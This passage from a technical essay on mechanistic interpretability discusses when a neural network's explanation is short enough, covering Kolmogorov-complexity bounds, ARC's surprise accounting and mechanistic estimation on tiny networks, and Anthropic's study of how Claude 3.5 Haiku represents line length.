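Shah therefore predicted that a much higher learning rate (the size of each training step) would speed up grokking once it had begun. In Lieberum's first experiment, on modular addition, a tenfold increase shortened grokking from about 1,700 steps to 150, but a hundredfold increase ruined the network's accuracy. In Pope's runs, a fiftyfold increase helped, while a tenfold increase kept the network from ever generalising fully. On modular division, a fivefold increase after grokking had begun undid the network's progress, and on a permutation task no increase worked. Shah gave up the prediction. These results count against his account of grokking, but they don't confirm Pope's, because nobody in the exchange measured whether circuits were merging.

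### Small weights and short programs

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a more general link between small weights and simplicity. For a function f with Kolmogorov complexity K(f), here the length of the shortest program that computes f, Musat shows that

min ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f).

The minimum is over all networks of a certain type that compute f. The weights are multiples of a fixed step δ, and p specifies the kind of norm, with p = 2 for ordinary weight decay. If every non-zero weight is δ or −δ, the left side is the number of non-zero weights. The symbol ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows without limit.

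The proof has two halves. First, a short program can reproduce any network with few non-zero weights by listing the positions and values of those weights. With N non-zero weights, each position takes about log₂ N bits, so a network with a small norm always has a short description. Second, a network with few non-zero weights can run any short program. Musat stores the program in the pattern of zero and non-zero entries in a large weight matrix, then adds a small set of weights that reads the pattern and runs the program. Each non-zero weight again carries a logarithmic number of bits, so the two halves give matching bounds.

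Musat also derives a guarantee about generalisation. If a network gets all n training examples right, its error rate on new inputs is very probably below about

(description length of the network in bits) / n.

With 3,831 training sums, a network that took 380 bits to describe would get at most about 10% of sums wrong. At 26,000 bits, the length of a table of the training sums, the limit is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. This supports looking for short explanations of networks that generalise, but a network can generalise without having a short description. For example, a network with both an adder and a redundant table generalises perfectly but still takes many bits to describe.

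The theorem applies to "looped" networks, which run the same layers repeatedly and have unlimited memory, so they can carry out any computation. It doesn't cover an ordinary transformer, which runs its layers once, although Musat cites a similar result by Jacot that relates weight norm to the number of logic gates needed to approximate a function. Musat's theorem also concerns only the network with the smallest possible norm, and he leaves open whether training ever finds that network. The theorem's two sides match only for very complex functions, so it is not much use for a rule of a few dozen bits.

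Even a network with the smallest possible norm might not contain the mechanism a researcher hopes to find. K(f) depends only on which function the network computes, and even a short program can compute sums by generating the complete table and looking up the answer. The network in Musat's proof is an extreme case. It stores a compressed program as a pattern of zeros and then runs it. Its description is about as short as possible, but a researcher who ablated its parts one by one would struggle to work out what the program does.

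### Explanatory optimism

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) starts from a general principle instead of the details of training. It proposes the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", which in its strong form holds that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence, provided that the intelligence has "implicit explanatory knowledge" and belongs to a suitable "explanatory complexity class". The weak form claims this for most of what is important, not all of it.

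The principle would be false if a model relied on "alien concepts", meaning concepts that nobody can translate into human terms. An unfamiliar concept doesn't count if people could learn it with effort and a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the principle to universal computation. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, and perhaps any mind above some threshold can likewise understand any other mind of the same class. But they have not defined these classes, and they say they offer no argument that the principle is true.

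They do argue that interpretability research can't succeed unless some version of the principle is true. That may be a good reason to investigate it, but it isn't evidence that the principle holds for neural networks. The principle is also weaker than the minimal-mechanism assumption. It allows people unlimited time, memory aids and other tools, so a network with forty separate mechanisms would satisfy it if people could eventually understand all forty.

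### The no-coincidence principle

A different principle comes from mathematics, where Gowers (2023) holds that an apparently outrageous coincidence always has a reason. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, he asks why mathematicians are so confident that every digit appears equally often in π when nobody has proved it. He answers that a bias would need a reason, and almost any reason he can imagine would have produced a visible bias within the first million digits. People have computed 62.8 trillion digits without finding one.

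For instance, e^(π√163) differs from a whole number by less than a trillionth. This apparent accident occurs because the number equals 640,320³ + 744 plus some extremely small terms. Gowers limits his principle to sufficiently natural statements, because anyone can construct a coincidence by choosing an artificial statement. In *Opinion 90*, Doron Zeilberger calls the principle an unproved and unprovable belief that most mathematicians take for granted.

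The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, has tried to turn the principle into a precise conjecture. Its paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* concerns reversible circuits, which are arrangements of logic gates that never send two different inputs to the same output. These are circuits in the computer-science sense, not parts of a neural network. For a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, the surprising property is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

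For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved randomly, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such cases. The chance of finding none is about e^(−1,024). A circuit with no such cases almost certainly has some structure that prevents them. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

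According to the conjecture, there is a fast checking procedure that takes a circuit and a hint. Every circuit with the property has some reasonably short hint that makes the procedure accept, while for 99% of random circuits no hint does. The hint serves as an explanation but is not a proof, because the procedure may occasionally accept a circuit that lacks the property. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, an open problem in complexity theory.

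ARC is interested in neural networks. A trained network predicts its training data far better than a random one, which would also be an outrageous coincidence unless something in its structure explained it. To decide whether a coincidence is outrageous, Jacob Hilton of ARC compares its improbability with the number of bits needed to state it. For example, 10 bits can specify 1,024 possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance of occurring, about ten will occur for no reason. The sums modulo 113 easily pass this test, because it takes perhaps a hundred bits to say that a network adds correctly, but the chance of it getting the sums right by luck is 1 in 2^61,000.

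There is still little evidence for the conjecture. Eric Neyman, also of ARC, reports that small reversible circuits with the surprising property had very obvious structure. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, suggest replacing reversible circuits with random neural networks to bring the question closer to machine learning. They show that very wide random networks give nearly independent outputs if their activation function (the non-linear step applied at each neuron) averages to zero on normally distributed inputs. A surprising pattern in the outputs of such a network would therefore be hard to attribute to chance.

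Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't give interpretability researchers the kind of explanation they usually want. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) does not require people to understand its explanations, which are meant for algorithms that detect anomalies or estimate the risk of rare failures. The hint may also be longer than the circuit, as long as its length does not grow too quickly with the circuit's size. ARC suspects that a hint of roughly the circuit's length is enough, but that would still be no shorter than the circuit.

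The reason for a coincidence also doesn't have to be a single mechanism. In *What Are Mathematical Coincidences?*, Marc Lange argues that facts can each be partly explained by the same thing and still have no common explanation. Similarly, a network that stores 3,831 sums separately gets them all right because training supplied the right answers, but each answer has its own cause inside the network.

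### A short recipe for a long network

Perhaps the simple explanation describes the training rather than the network. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. People understand this code well enough to teach it and to build variants. The trained network has millions of weights, which anyone can inspect, but nobody can explain in similarly simple terms how they distinguish a cat from a dog.

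Lillicrap and Kording think this is because most of the information in the weights comes from the world. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones. Such facts, like the capitals of countries, have to be stored one by one. Games also vary in how much a few rules can capture. Three rules are enough never to lose at tic-tac-toe, even though there are 255,168 possible games. Any short list of rules for Go leaves out much that would improve play, and centuries of instruction books have not produced a compact method.

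One might reply that the short training code proves that the weights have a short description after all. In a sense it does. Anyone with the code, the data and the random seed (the number that fixes all random choices) can run the training again and get the same weights, if the computer does its arithmetic in the same way. Therefore

K(weights) ≤ length of code + length of data + length of seed + a constant.

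For modular addition, one line of code can generate the data. Suppose the entire script has 100 lines of 50 characters each, which takes 40,000 bits. A network with 200,000 weights of 32 bits each takes 6.4 million bits to write out, so the script is 160 times shorter.

Suppose we stop the same run early, when the network has memorised the training sums but still fails on the others. The script that produces this network differs only in the number of steps, so the bound on its description length is practically the same. We therefore can't use the bound to tell whether a network relies on a memorised table or a general rule. The bound would be just as low for the random weights at the start of the run, which contain no mechanism for addition.

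The script explains how the network came to have its weights, but to find out what happens when we remove an attention head, we would still have to run the script and examine the resulting network. The bound is also very weak for a language model, because the data are enormous and most of them, like the facts about balloons, can't be generated by a short program.

Lillicrap and Kording conclude that researchers should focus for now on how networks learn. They allow that someone may yet find an intermediate language in which trained networks have compact descriptions. They also expect good models where the world itself is simple, as with the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head moves. Modular addition is simple too, since one rule generates every example. Their argument is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a compact mechanism accounts for everything a language model knows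 about balloons, but no reason to doubt that a network trained on modular addition has one.

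## When is there no reason to look for a simpler explanation?

A researcher who has a long explanation of a network but hasn't found a shorter one has to decide whether to keep searching. No program can compute the length of the shortest explanation in every case, so the researcher needs another way to decide. In the Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, Hilton (2024) suggests looking at the process that produced the network. The more selection it took to produce a behaviour, the more bits a good explanation of it may need.

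### Surprise accounting

Surprise accounting measures how surprising a behaviour remains once we have an explanation of it:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

Both terms are in bits. An event of probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p), so a fair coin landing heads counts as 1 bit and ten heads in a row count as 10. The first term counts whatever had to turn out a certain way, for no apparent reason, for the explanation to apply. The second term measures how unlikely the behaviour would be if chance decided everything the explanation leaves out. Without the first term, a list of everything the network does would be a perfect explanation.

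To calculate the second term, we need a default assumption about everything the explanation leaves out. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses the "presumption of independence", which treats two things as unrelated until someone points out a connection between them. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), where each x is TRUE half the time. Each bracket is TRUE a quarter of the time. If we treat the brackets as unrelated, we estimate that the whole formula is TRUE 1/16 of the time. Once someone points out that both brackets contain x₂, the estimate rises to 1/8, which is correct.

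Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, study a hypothetical algorithm, a "heuristic estimator", that makes such estimates. They write G(Y | π) for its estimate of a quantity Y given an argument π, and argue that it should not be able to predict its own errors. In the simplest version,

G(Y − G(Y | π) | π) = 0.

An argument that includes the shared x₂ gives a reason to think 1/16 is too low. An estimator that is given this argument and still outputs 1/16 therefore violates the condition.

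Such an estimate is not a proof, because a new observation can overturn it. Hilton considers proofs too strict for large networks. A proof has to allow for the worst that any interaction between the network's parts could do, including interactions that don't matter to the behaviour, and each allowance weakens the guarantee. Researchers who study circuits already use a looser standard. If they find that one neuron detects curves in an image and feeds a later curve detector, they assume that no other neuron cancels its signal unless they find one that does. With ARC's support, Jason Gross and colleagues wrote compact proofs about the accuracy of a small transformer. ARC's later heuristic estimate for the same network was much closer to the true accuracy than the lower bounds from the proofs.

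### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

Hilton's main example is a Boolean circuit with eight inputs, built from AND, OR and NOT gates. Its top and bottom halves both use the same eight inputs. In each half, four gates combine the inputs in pairs, two gates combine the results, and one more gives that half's output. A final gate combines the two halves. Any signal may pass through a NOT before it enters a gate. The arrangement looks random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of input values.

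With no explanation, each output could equally well have been FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits.

The simplest observation is that the final gate is an OR. It could have been an AND, so this costs 1 bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations it can receive, which makes 256 TRUEs less surprising:

1 + 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 107.25 bits.

The NOTs also follow a pattern. The circuit has 15 pairs of corresponding connections, one of each pair in the top half and one in the bottom half. In the eight pairs that carry the inputs, exactly one of the two connections has a NOT. In the other seven, either both have one or neither does. Each pair could have gone either way, so the pattern costs 15 bits. It means that the two halves start from opposite values, with a correlation of −1. Nobody has yet noticed anything about the other gates, so we presume that each is an AND or an OR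 at random. The correlation then halves at every layer, to −0.5, −0.25 and finally −0.125. The two signals that reach the final OR are therefore slightly less likely to both be FALSE, and the probability of TRUE rises from 0.75 to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125. The total is now

16 + 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 107.17 bits.

Lastly, wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. This pattern takes 7 bits to specify, one for each pair of gates. By De Morgan's laws, the negation of "A and B" is "not A or not B", so the two patterns together make the bottom half the negation of the top half. One of the two halves is therefore always TRUE, so no surprise remains.

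| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| … and the NOTs follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| … and ANDs face ORs | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOTs takes 15 bits to describe and saves barely more than that. If someone had noticed the pattern of ANDs and ORs first, the total would have risen to 114.25 bits, because that pattern doesn't help while we assume the NOTs are random. But together the two patterns save 84 bits. A researcher who discards every observation that doesn't lower the total by itself could therefore get stuck at 107 bits, with no sign that 23 is possible.

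### The stopping rule

Hilton therefore compares the total with the amount of optimisation, also measured in bits, that went into producing the behaviour. Picking the best of N random candidates amounts to log₂ N bits of optimisation, because it makes a one-in-N event likely. If the two numbers match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

In the example, Hilton knows how much optimisation there was because he built the circuit. He drew the top half at random, added a negated copy of it, and joined the halves with an OR. This fixed 23 choices that would otherwise have been random: seven gates, 15 NOTs and the final OR. These are the 23 choices counted in the last explanation.

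If the total is far larger than the optimisation, an explanation is probably missing. Suppose we had stopped at 107 bits. Hilton's method accounts for 23 of them, which would leave 84 to luck, and by the no-coincidence principle a coincidence that large almost certainly has a reason. A gap of two or three bits would mean little, since events with a probability of one in four or one in eight are common.

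Some surprising facts have no explanation except that somebody selected for them. Suppose someone generates a million random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. That average will be surprising by about 20 bits, but nothing in the network's structure has to explain it. ARC discusses a similar case in *Competing with sampling* and accepts that the only explanation there is the selection itself. A researcher who ignored the 20 bits of selection would keep looking for a mechanism that doesn't exist.

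A match does not guarantee that there is no simpler explanation, though. Hilton allowed that his circuit might contain further structure if his construction was "accidentally redundant", and it was slightly redundant, because making the bottom half an exact negation took more optimisation than the behaviour required. If we use De Morgan's laws to move all the NOTs back to the inputs, the circuit always outputs TRUE as long as no pair of corresponding gates consists of two ANDs. Each pair can be two ORs or one of each. A random pair meets this weaker condition three times out of four, so checking it takes log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.42 bits instead of 1, and the total drops from 23 bits to about 19.

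### When a lookup table is good enough

Hilton applies the same standard to networks that memorise. An explanation that uses how the network generalises may have lower total surprise than a lookup table, but if no explanation does, the table is good enough.

When a network has learned 100 random digits, a table of them takes 332 bits and predicts every digit exactly. Training also had to supply 332 bits to select the right digit in each of the 100 cases, so there is no reason to expect a better explanation than the table.

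An explanation is missing, however, for the network that learned all the sums modulo 113. A table of all its answers takes about 87,000 bits, but the answers checked in training provide only about 26,000 bits of selection. The other 61,000 would have to come from luck. Earlier in the same training run, when the network knew only the training sums, a table of 26,000 bits would have matched the selection from training.

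The comparison is much less useful when training covers every possible input. If a network learns all 100 sums modulo 10, a table of the answers takes 332 bits, and training checked 332 bits' worth of answers. The two figures match even if the network adds. An explanation based on the adder might take far fewer bits in total, but the comparison would not show this, because 332 bits is only an upper limit on the optimisation. If training finds adders easily, it needed far less optimisation, and comparing the table with the correct figure would have shown that the table was too long.

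### Testing the rule on tiny networks

Trained networks are a harder test than a hand-built circuit. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC says it has "full understanding" of a network when the total surprise of its explanation, measured in bits, is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. The explanation must be a mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy, which is deduced from the weights instead of measured by running the network on examples. For a network that chooses among ten positions, 10% would be a very crude mechanistic estimate.

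ARC has worked most on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a set of hidden neurons after each:

new h = ReLU(W_hh × old h + W_hi × x).

Here x is the number just read, h is the list of hidden activations, W_hh and W_hi are weights, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. After the last number, a third set of weights turns h into a score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the answer.

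The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has two hidden neurons and ten weights, and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁. The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one, and the network gets it wrong about once in 13,000 times. Let Δ be the score for the second position minus the score for the first. The possible inputs fall into six regions, and in each of them

Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

where a₀ and a₁ are positive but differ from region to region. The answer is right if Δ has the same sign as x₀ − x₁. In four regions, this only requires the right one of the two coefficients to be larger. The other two regions contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the correct answer changes, so the coefficients there have to be almost equal. They agree to about one part in 2,048. From this mismatch ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured one.

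The calculation leaves almost no surprise, so nearly all of the total comes from what ARC had to check:

- the signs of the ten weights, and whether each of the four weights in W_hh is larger or smaller than 1 in size: 14 bits;
- which coefficient is larger in each of four regions: 4 bits;
- the two near-equalities, at 11 bits each: 22 bits.

The total is 40 bits. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of optimisation, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal to get so few errors.

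Checking regions one by one counts as full understanding only because there are so few. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so for larger networks the checks would soon take more bits than the weights contain. Training can't put more optimisation into a network than its weights can hold, so an explanation that checks every region would certainly be too long.

The next network has 32 parameters, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries in its weights to cover several regions with one check. The resulting estimates were roughly as efficient as running the network on random samples. ARC believes it "more-or-less" understands this network fully, but is less sure than with the smaller one. It also used what it learned to build a network by hand with 99.99% accuracy.

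### The network with 432 parameters

With sixteen hidden neurons and sequences of ten numbers, ARC could no longer work through the regions. This network has an accuracy of 95.3%. ARC looked for features instead, and found that two neurons, which it numbers 2 and 4, receive almost nothing from the others. They follow approximately these rules:

new n₂ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄), and new n₄ = ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄).

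Suppose the first numbers are 3, 1 and 5. After the 3, neuron 2 holds 0 and neuron 4 holds 3. After the 1, they hold 3 and 0, and after the 5, they hold 3 and 2. Neuron 2 stores the largest number before the latest one, and neuron 4 stores how much the latest number raised that maximum. Their sum is the largest number so far (or zero, if all were negative).

Three further neurons build on these two. Neuron 7 holds the largest number so far minus the latest one. Neuron 6 holds the same difference but leaves out the second-to-last number when finding the largest, and neuron 1 leaves out the third-to-last. Leaving a number out changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number, so these "leave-one-out" maxima are useful for this task. ARC built a network by hand that calculates all ten and reaches 99% accuracy.

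This explanation covers only five of the sixteen neurons, though it looks like the general one we would hope to find. Most of the other eleven have dense connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in its hand-built network, which has 22 neurons. ARC also treated approximate rules as exact, which causes larger errors as the neurons become more complicated. As a result, it couldn't turn its findings into an adequate estimate of the 95.3%. Without that estimate, ARC can't calculate how many bits of surprise remain and compare them with the optimisation.

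Readers took up the problem in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One of them described neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 by a single formula. Let M be the largest number so far, S the second-largest, and δ the number of steps since M appeared. After the hidden-to-hidden weights, each neuron's value is close to

a(δ) × M + b(δ) × max(S, 0),

with different functions a and b for each neuron. The fit was very good over all (R² = 0.992, where 1 is perfect), though only about 0.95 for some subsets. The reader said that this was far from complete by ARC's standards. It only partly explained how the weights produce the pattern, and left open how the network keeps track of the position of the second-largest number.

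A second reader, Martin Keane, found that almost any ablation badly hurt accuracy, so the network seems to use all its neurons. But replacing every input except the two largest with zero raised accuracy to 100%. He then suggested that the network might represent position using a spiral. The hidden activations follow the spiral as time passes, and the output weights convert the angle along it into a position. A shift about a quarter of the size distinguishes sequences in which the largest number comes first from those in which the second-largest does.

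Another commenter asked whether Keane could turn this into an estimate of accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane replied with a calculation that fixes which neurons are active at each step, so that every step is linear and the steps can be multiplied into a single matrix. However, each ordered pair of positions for the two largest numbers has a different matrix, and ten positions give 90 such pairs. Each matrix acts on the scores in only two or three main directions, so a rule may connect them, but Keane had not yet derived an accuracy figure from them. He considered the description in his first attempt "pretty lengthy" and thought it needed to be more compact.

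### Mechanistic estimates compared with sampling

ARC now concentrates on a second standard, which it considers easier to meet and more useful in practice. This standard compares the accuracy of a mechanistic estimate with that of sampling for the same amount of computation. Sampling means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. For the ten-parameter network, the mechanistic estimate took only a few operations to reach a precision that would have required tens of thousands of samples. ARC says that even matching sampling on the 432-parameter network would be a major breakthrough.

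Suppose that a heuristic argument gives an estimate of 0 for the average output of a network that takes n bits as input, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that we try. Sampling gives an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimator should instead give 100/2ⁿ, because it has found no reason for the other inputs to behave like those 100. If the network always outputs 1, ARC expects a short explanation to exist, and the estimator can change its estimate once it has that explanation.

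In *Competing with sampling*, ARC conjectures that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well as sampling if it has a suitable explanation. Averaging 1/ε² random samples gives an expected squared error of

ε² × the variance of the output.

Under this "matching sampling principle", the estimator should stay within the same error as sampling in about the same time, using an explanation roughly no longer than the network's parameters. To rule out explanations that just state the average, ARC requires the estimator to answer many randomly chosen, related questions with the same explanation.

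One of ARC's examples shows how far such an explanation has to go. A simple heuristic estimate predicts that a circuit with 100 binary inputs will output 1 half the time, but it actually does so 49% of the time. Over 2¹⁰⁰ unrelated cases, this difference could not arise by chance, so the circuit must have some structure that the estimate missed. Perhaps several gates share inputs, as in the formula with x₂, and the explanation should include that. Or perhaps only the first ten inputs matter. Then there are only 1,024 different cases, and 49% is well within what 1,024 coin tosses would give. The explanation should then include the fact that the other 90 inputs are irrelevant, but there is no further explanation of the one-percentage-point difference to find, so the estimator should just check the 1,024 cases.

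The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since had some success with untrained networks. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, published in May 2026, estimates the average output of networks with random weights without running them, by tracking how the averages, variances and correlations of the activations change from layer to layer. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions of the method beat sampling over a wide range of amounts of computation, and in some cases needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations. Many of these versions still took longer than sampling on actual hardware, since ARC had not tried to make them fast.

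These methods become less effective as networks get deeper, so ARC started a public contest. *Predicting a network without running*, by jamesrahenry, is a participant's account of the contest's first phase in August 2026. On networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons, methods that sampled cleverly stayed ahead of those that used only formulas. One team replaced the approximations in the standard formula with exact values and found that even this version would have placed only about fifth. The final scores, on networks the participants had not seen, were still pending.

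None of this solves the 432-parameter network, which is both trained and recurrent. Training can create complicated correlations that the current methods don't track, and the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that good estimates for trained networks are difficult "even for tiny models". ARC also expects recurrent networks, even with random weights, to be much harder than the kind in its contest.

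### How reliable are the bits?

The stopping rule requires two numbers, and for a trained network neither is certain. Hilton knew the optimisation behind his Boolean circuit because he had designed it. For the ten-parameter network, ARC argued that training probably needed about as many bits of optimisation as ARC's explanation used. That is plausible, but it isn't an independent measurement, because it assumes that the near-equal coefficients were what training had to achieve. The size of the weights sets a firm upper limit on the bits of optimisation. At 32 bits each, ten weights hold 320 bits, so an explanation eight times as long as ARC's would still be within the limit. For the 432-parameter network, the limit is almost 14,000 bits. This rules out only extremely long explanations, so one that stays below the limit may still be much too long.

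Hilton expects that researchers will eventually have to build explanations in parallel with training, to take into account how the network was optimised. ARC has no general method for this yet.

The number of bits counted for an explanation depends on which alternatives were possible. In the comments on *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a reader asked why noticing that the final gate is an OR counts as only 1 bit, and whether specifying which gate it is should add more bits. Hilton replied that he had assumed a "reference class" of circuits in which each gate is randomly an AND or an OR, and each connection randomly does or doesn't have a NOT. He called this choice somewhat arbitrary and an obstacle to making the method precise, and said that the core issue remained unresolved.

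Adding a third kind of gate shows how much the choice of reference class matters. XOR outputs TRUE if exactly one of its two inputs is TRUE. If every gate were equally likely to be an AND, an OR or an XOR, the final OR and the seven matching gates would each take log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits to specify instead of 1, and the total would be 27.7 bits instead of 23. But Hilton's construction would then also have fixed 27.7 bits' worth of choices, so the two sides would still match. The comparison is therefore safer than the total alone, as long as both sides use the same reference class. This is hard to ensure for a trained network, where one side comes from an analysis of the weights and the other from a guess about training.

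Deciding what counts as a separate surprise is also difficult. Hilton says that if an explanation already accounts for a subcircuit's output, checking that output in a particular case should add no further surprise. Someone who overlooks this will count the same fact twice and may think that an explanation is missing when it isn't. There is also no standard software for the count. The programming library candle-mi has a function for the AlgZoo networks that is named after surprise accounting, but it reports how often a proposed explanation predicts the network's answer, not a number of bits.

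The method also seems to assume that we know what the network does on every input, which is rarely true outside small examples. Hilton responds by starting from what sampling can establish. If random tests suggest that the Boolean circuit outputs TRUE on at least 99% of inputs, the 23-bit explanation is probably still the best one for that fact, and it also implies that the circuit outputs TRUE on every input.

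### The difference from minimum description length

Hilton told a reader that surprise accounting and the minimum description length principle share a basic idea but solve different problems. Minimum description length is used to choose a model for some data. If the data are the 256 inputs and their outputs, it would choose a circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE, which is much simpler than the circuit we wanted to explain. Surprise accounting is used to explain why a given circuit behaves as it does. Gauderis and colleagues' requirement that an explanation reconstruct each component has a similar purpose.

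Surprise accounting also leaves out details that a full description has to include. Hilton's circuit has 15 gates, each an AND or an OR, and 30 connections, each with or without a NOT, so writing it down takes 45 bits. The explanation concerns 23 of these. The other 22, which surprise accounting doesn't count, describe the top half of the circuit. That half could have been arranged in any way, because its negated copy would still have made the output TRUE. A network can therefore have many irregular details without any explanation being missing, as long as its behaviour doesn't depend on how those details turned out.

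### Explanations that nobody can read

ARC's standard for when to stop looking for a simpler explanation doesn't involve human readers. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC says that neural networks will generally contain mathematical structures too complicated for people to understand fully. It imagines explanations in a formal language, perhaps as large as the network and just as hard to read, which an algorithm would use to estimate how often the network does something dangerous. Random sampling is a poor way to estimate this if the event is very rare. If a failure requires three unrelated conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, a direct estimate would take about 10¹⁸ samples. If an explanation identified the three conditions, an algorithm could estimate the probability of each separately with about a million samples and multiply the results.

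For that purpose, the explanation doesn't have to be one a person could follow. ARC describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not as "interpretability". Once the bits match, there is no longer a reason to suspect that the network contains a simpler mechanism, but a researcher who wants to understand the network may still have good reason to continue, for instance by looking for a notation that makes the same structure easier to follow.

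## When does the complexity come from the parts chosen for the description?

A new notation can shorten an explanation without changing anything in the network. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line. Their first account was a graph of many separate features, and their final one consists mostly of a few curves and rotations.

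### A graph of features

Many texts, such as old emails and court rulings, keep their lines within a fixed width. To predict such a text, a model must determine whether the next word fits on the current line, but its input tokens come without character counts. It has to compute how long the current line is, how long lines in this text can be, and how long the next word is. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' prompts, lines hold up to 50 characters and the current one already has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model predicts a line break with a probability of 0.79.

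Gurnee and colleagues looked for the relevant features with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once, with 10 million features. They then drew an attribution graph, which shows how features strengthen or weaken one another on a particular prompt. In this graph, features for the position in the current line and features for the width of the previous line together activate features for the distance to the limit. These combine with features for the next word to activate features that predict a line break.

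Each quantity had a family of features. Ten of them responded to the number of characters so far (the count). One was active at about 35 to 55 characters, another at about 45 to 65, and the ranges were wider at higher counts. For most counts, two of the ten were active.

### Ten features on one curve

To study the count, Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and put in new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. They averaged the model's activations after an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between these 150 averages, although the averages could have pointed in 150 unrelated directions. Within those six dimensions, the averages form a single twisting curve, somewhat like a helix, with the counts in order along it.

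Such a curve is a feature manifold, a curve or surface in activation space along which a quantity varies. The ten features mark places along it. When Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the activations from the ten features alone, they got almost the same curve, with slight kinks near those places.

They used two interventions to check that the model uses this curve. In the first, they set the activity in the subspace to zero at one early layer. This greatly increased the prediction error only where the next token was a line break. In the second, they took the prompt about aluminum and replaced the average activation for its true count, μ₄₂, with the average for another count c:

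new activation = old activation − μ₄₂ + μ_c.

They did this in three neighbouring early layers, at the last two tokens. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

A linear probe (a weighted sum of activations, fitted to predict a quantity) recovered the count with an R² of 0.985. This shows that the count can be read off linearly, but it doesn't establish the simpler hypothesis that the model stores the count as one number, which grows along a straight line. With 150 counts on a straight line, either neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart or the largest activations would have to be enormous. It would also be hard to compare the count with the line width.

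### Comparing two counts by rotation

An attention head computes a query vector at the current token and a key vector at each earlier token. It attends most to the tokens whose keys have the largest dot products with the query. The model represents the line width at the line-break tokens, on a curve similar to the one for the count. To detect that a line is nearly full, a head should attend to the previous line break when the count is slightly below the width.

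If the count i and the width k were plain numbers, their product would simply grow with both of them, and nothing special would happen near the limit. A circle solves this problem. Let i be a point at angle iθ on a circle of radius 1, and k a point at angle kθ. If the head rotates the first point by a further εθ, the dot product is

cos(θ(k − i − ε)),

which is largest when exactly ε characters remain. It depends only on the difference between k and i, so the same head works for lines of any width.

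One circle isn't precise enough. If it covers 150 counts, each step is 2.4 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.999, so the head could barely distinguish ε remaining characters from ε + 1. On a circle that turns ten times as fast, the cosine for one step falls to 0.91, but the positions repeat every 15 characters. Using both circles separates neighboring counts without confusing counts that are 15 apart, but takes four dimensions. The curve in Haiku is close to a combination of such circles. Gurnee and colleagues found that circles explain at most 10% less of its variation than the best choice of the same number of dimensions.

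They also found attention heads, which they call "boundary heads", whose weights perform this rotation. These heads line up each count with a slightly larger width, while a randomly chosen head in the same layer does not. The output of a single boundary head was almost one-dimensional, so after finding the first one, they predicted that there had to be others. They then found sets of about three heads, in which each head has a different offset. One of these heads gives similar outputs when 5 characters remain and when 17 remain, but the sum of all three heads' outputs distinguishes every distance in the relevant range.

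Near the end of the model, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word vary along almost perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can therefore separate the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the errors occur because the model doesn't always predict the next word correctly.

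### The complexity tax

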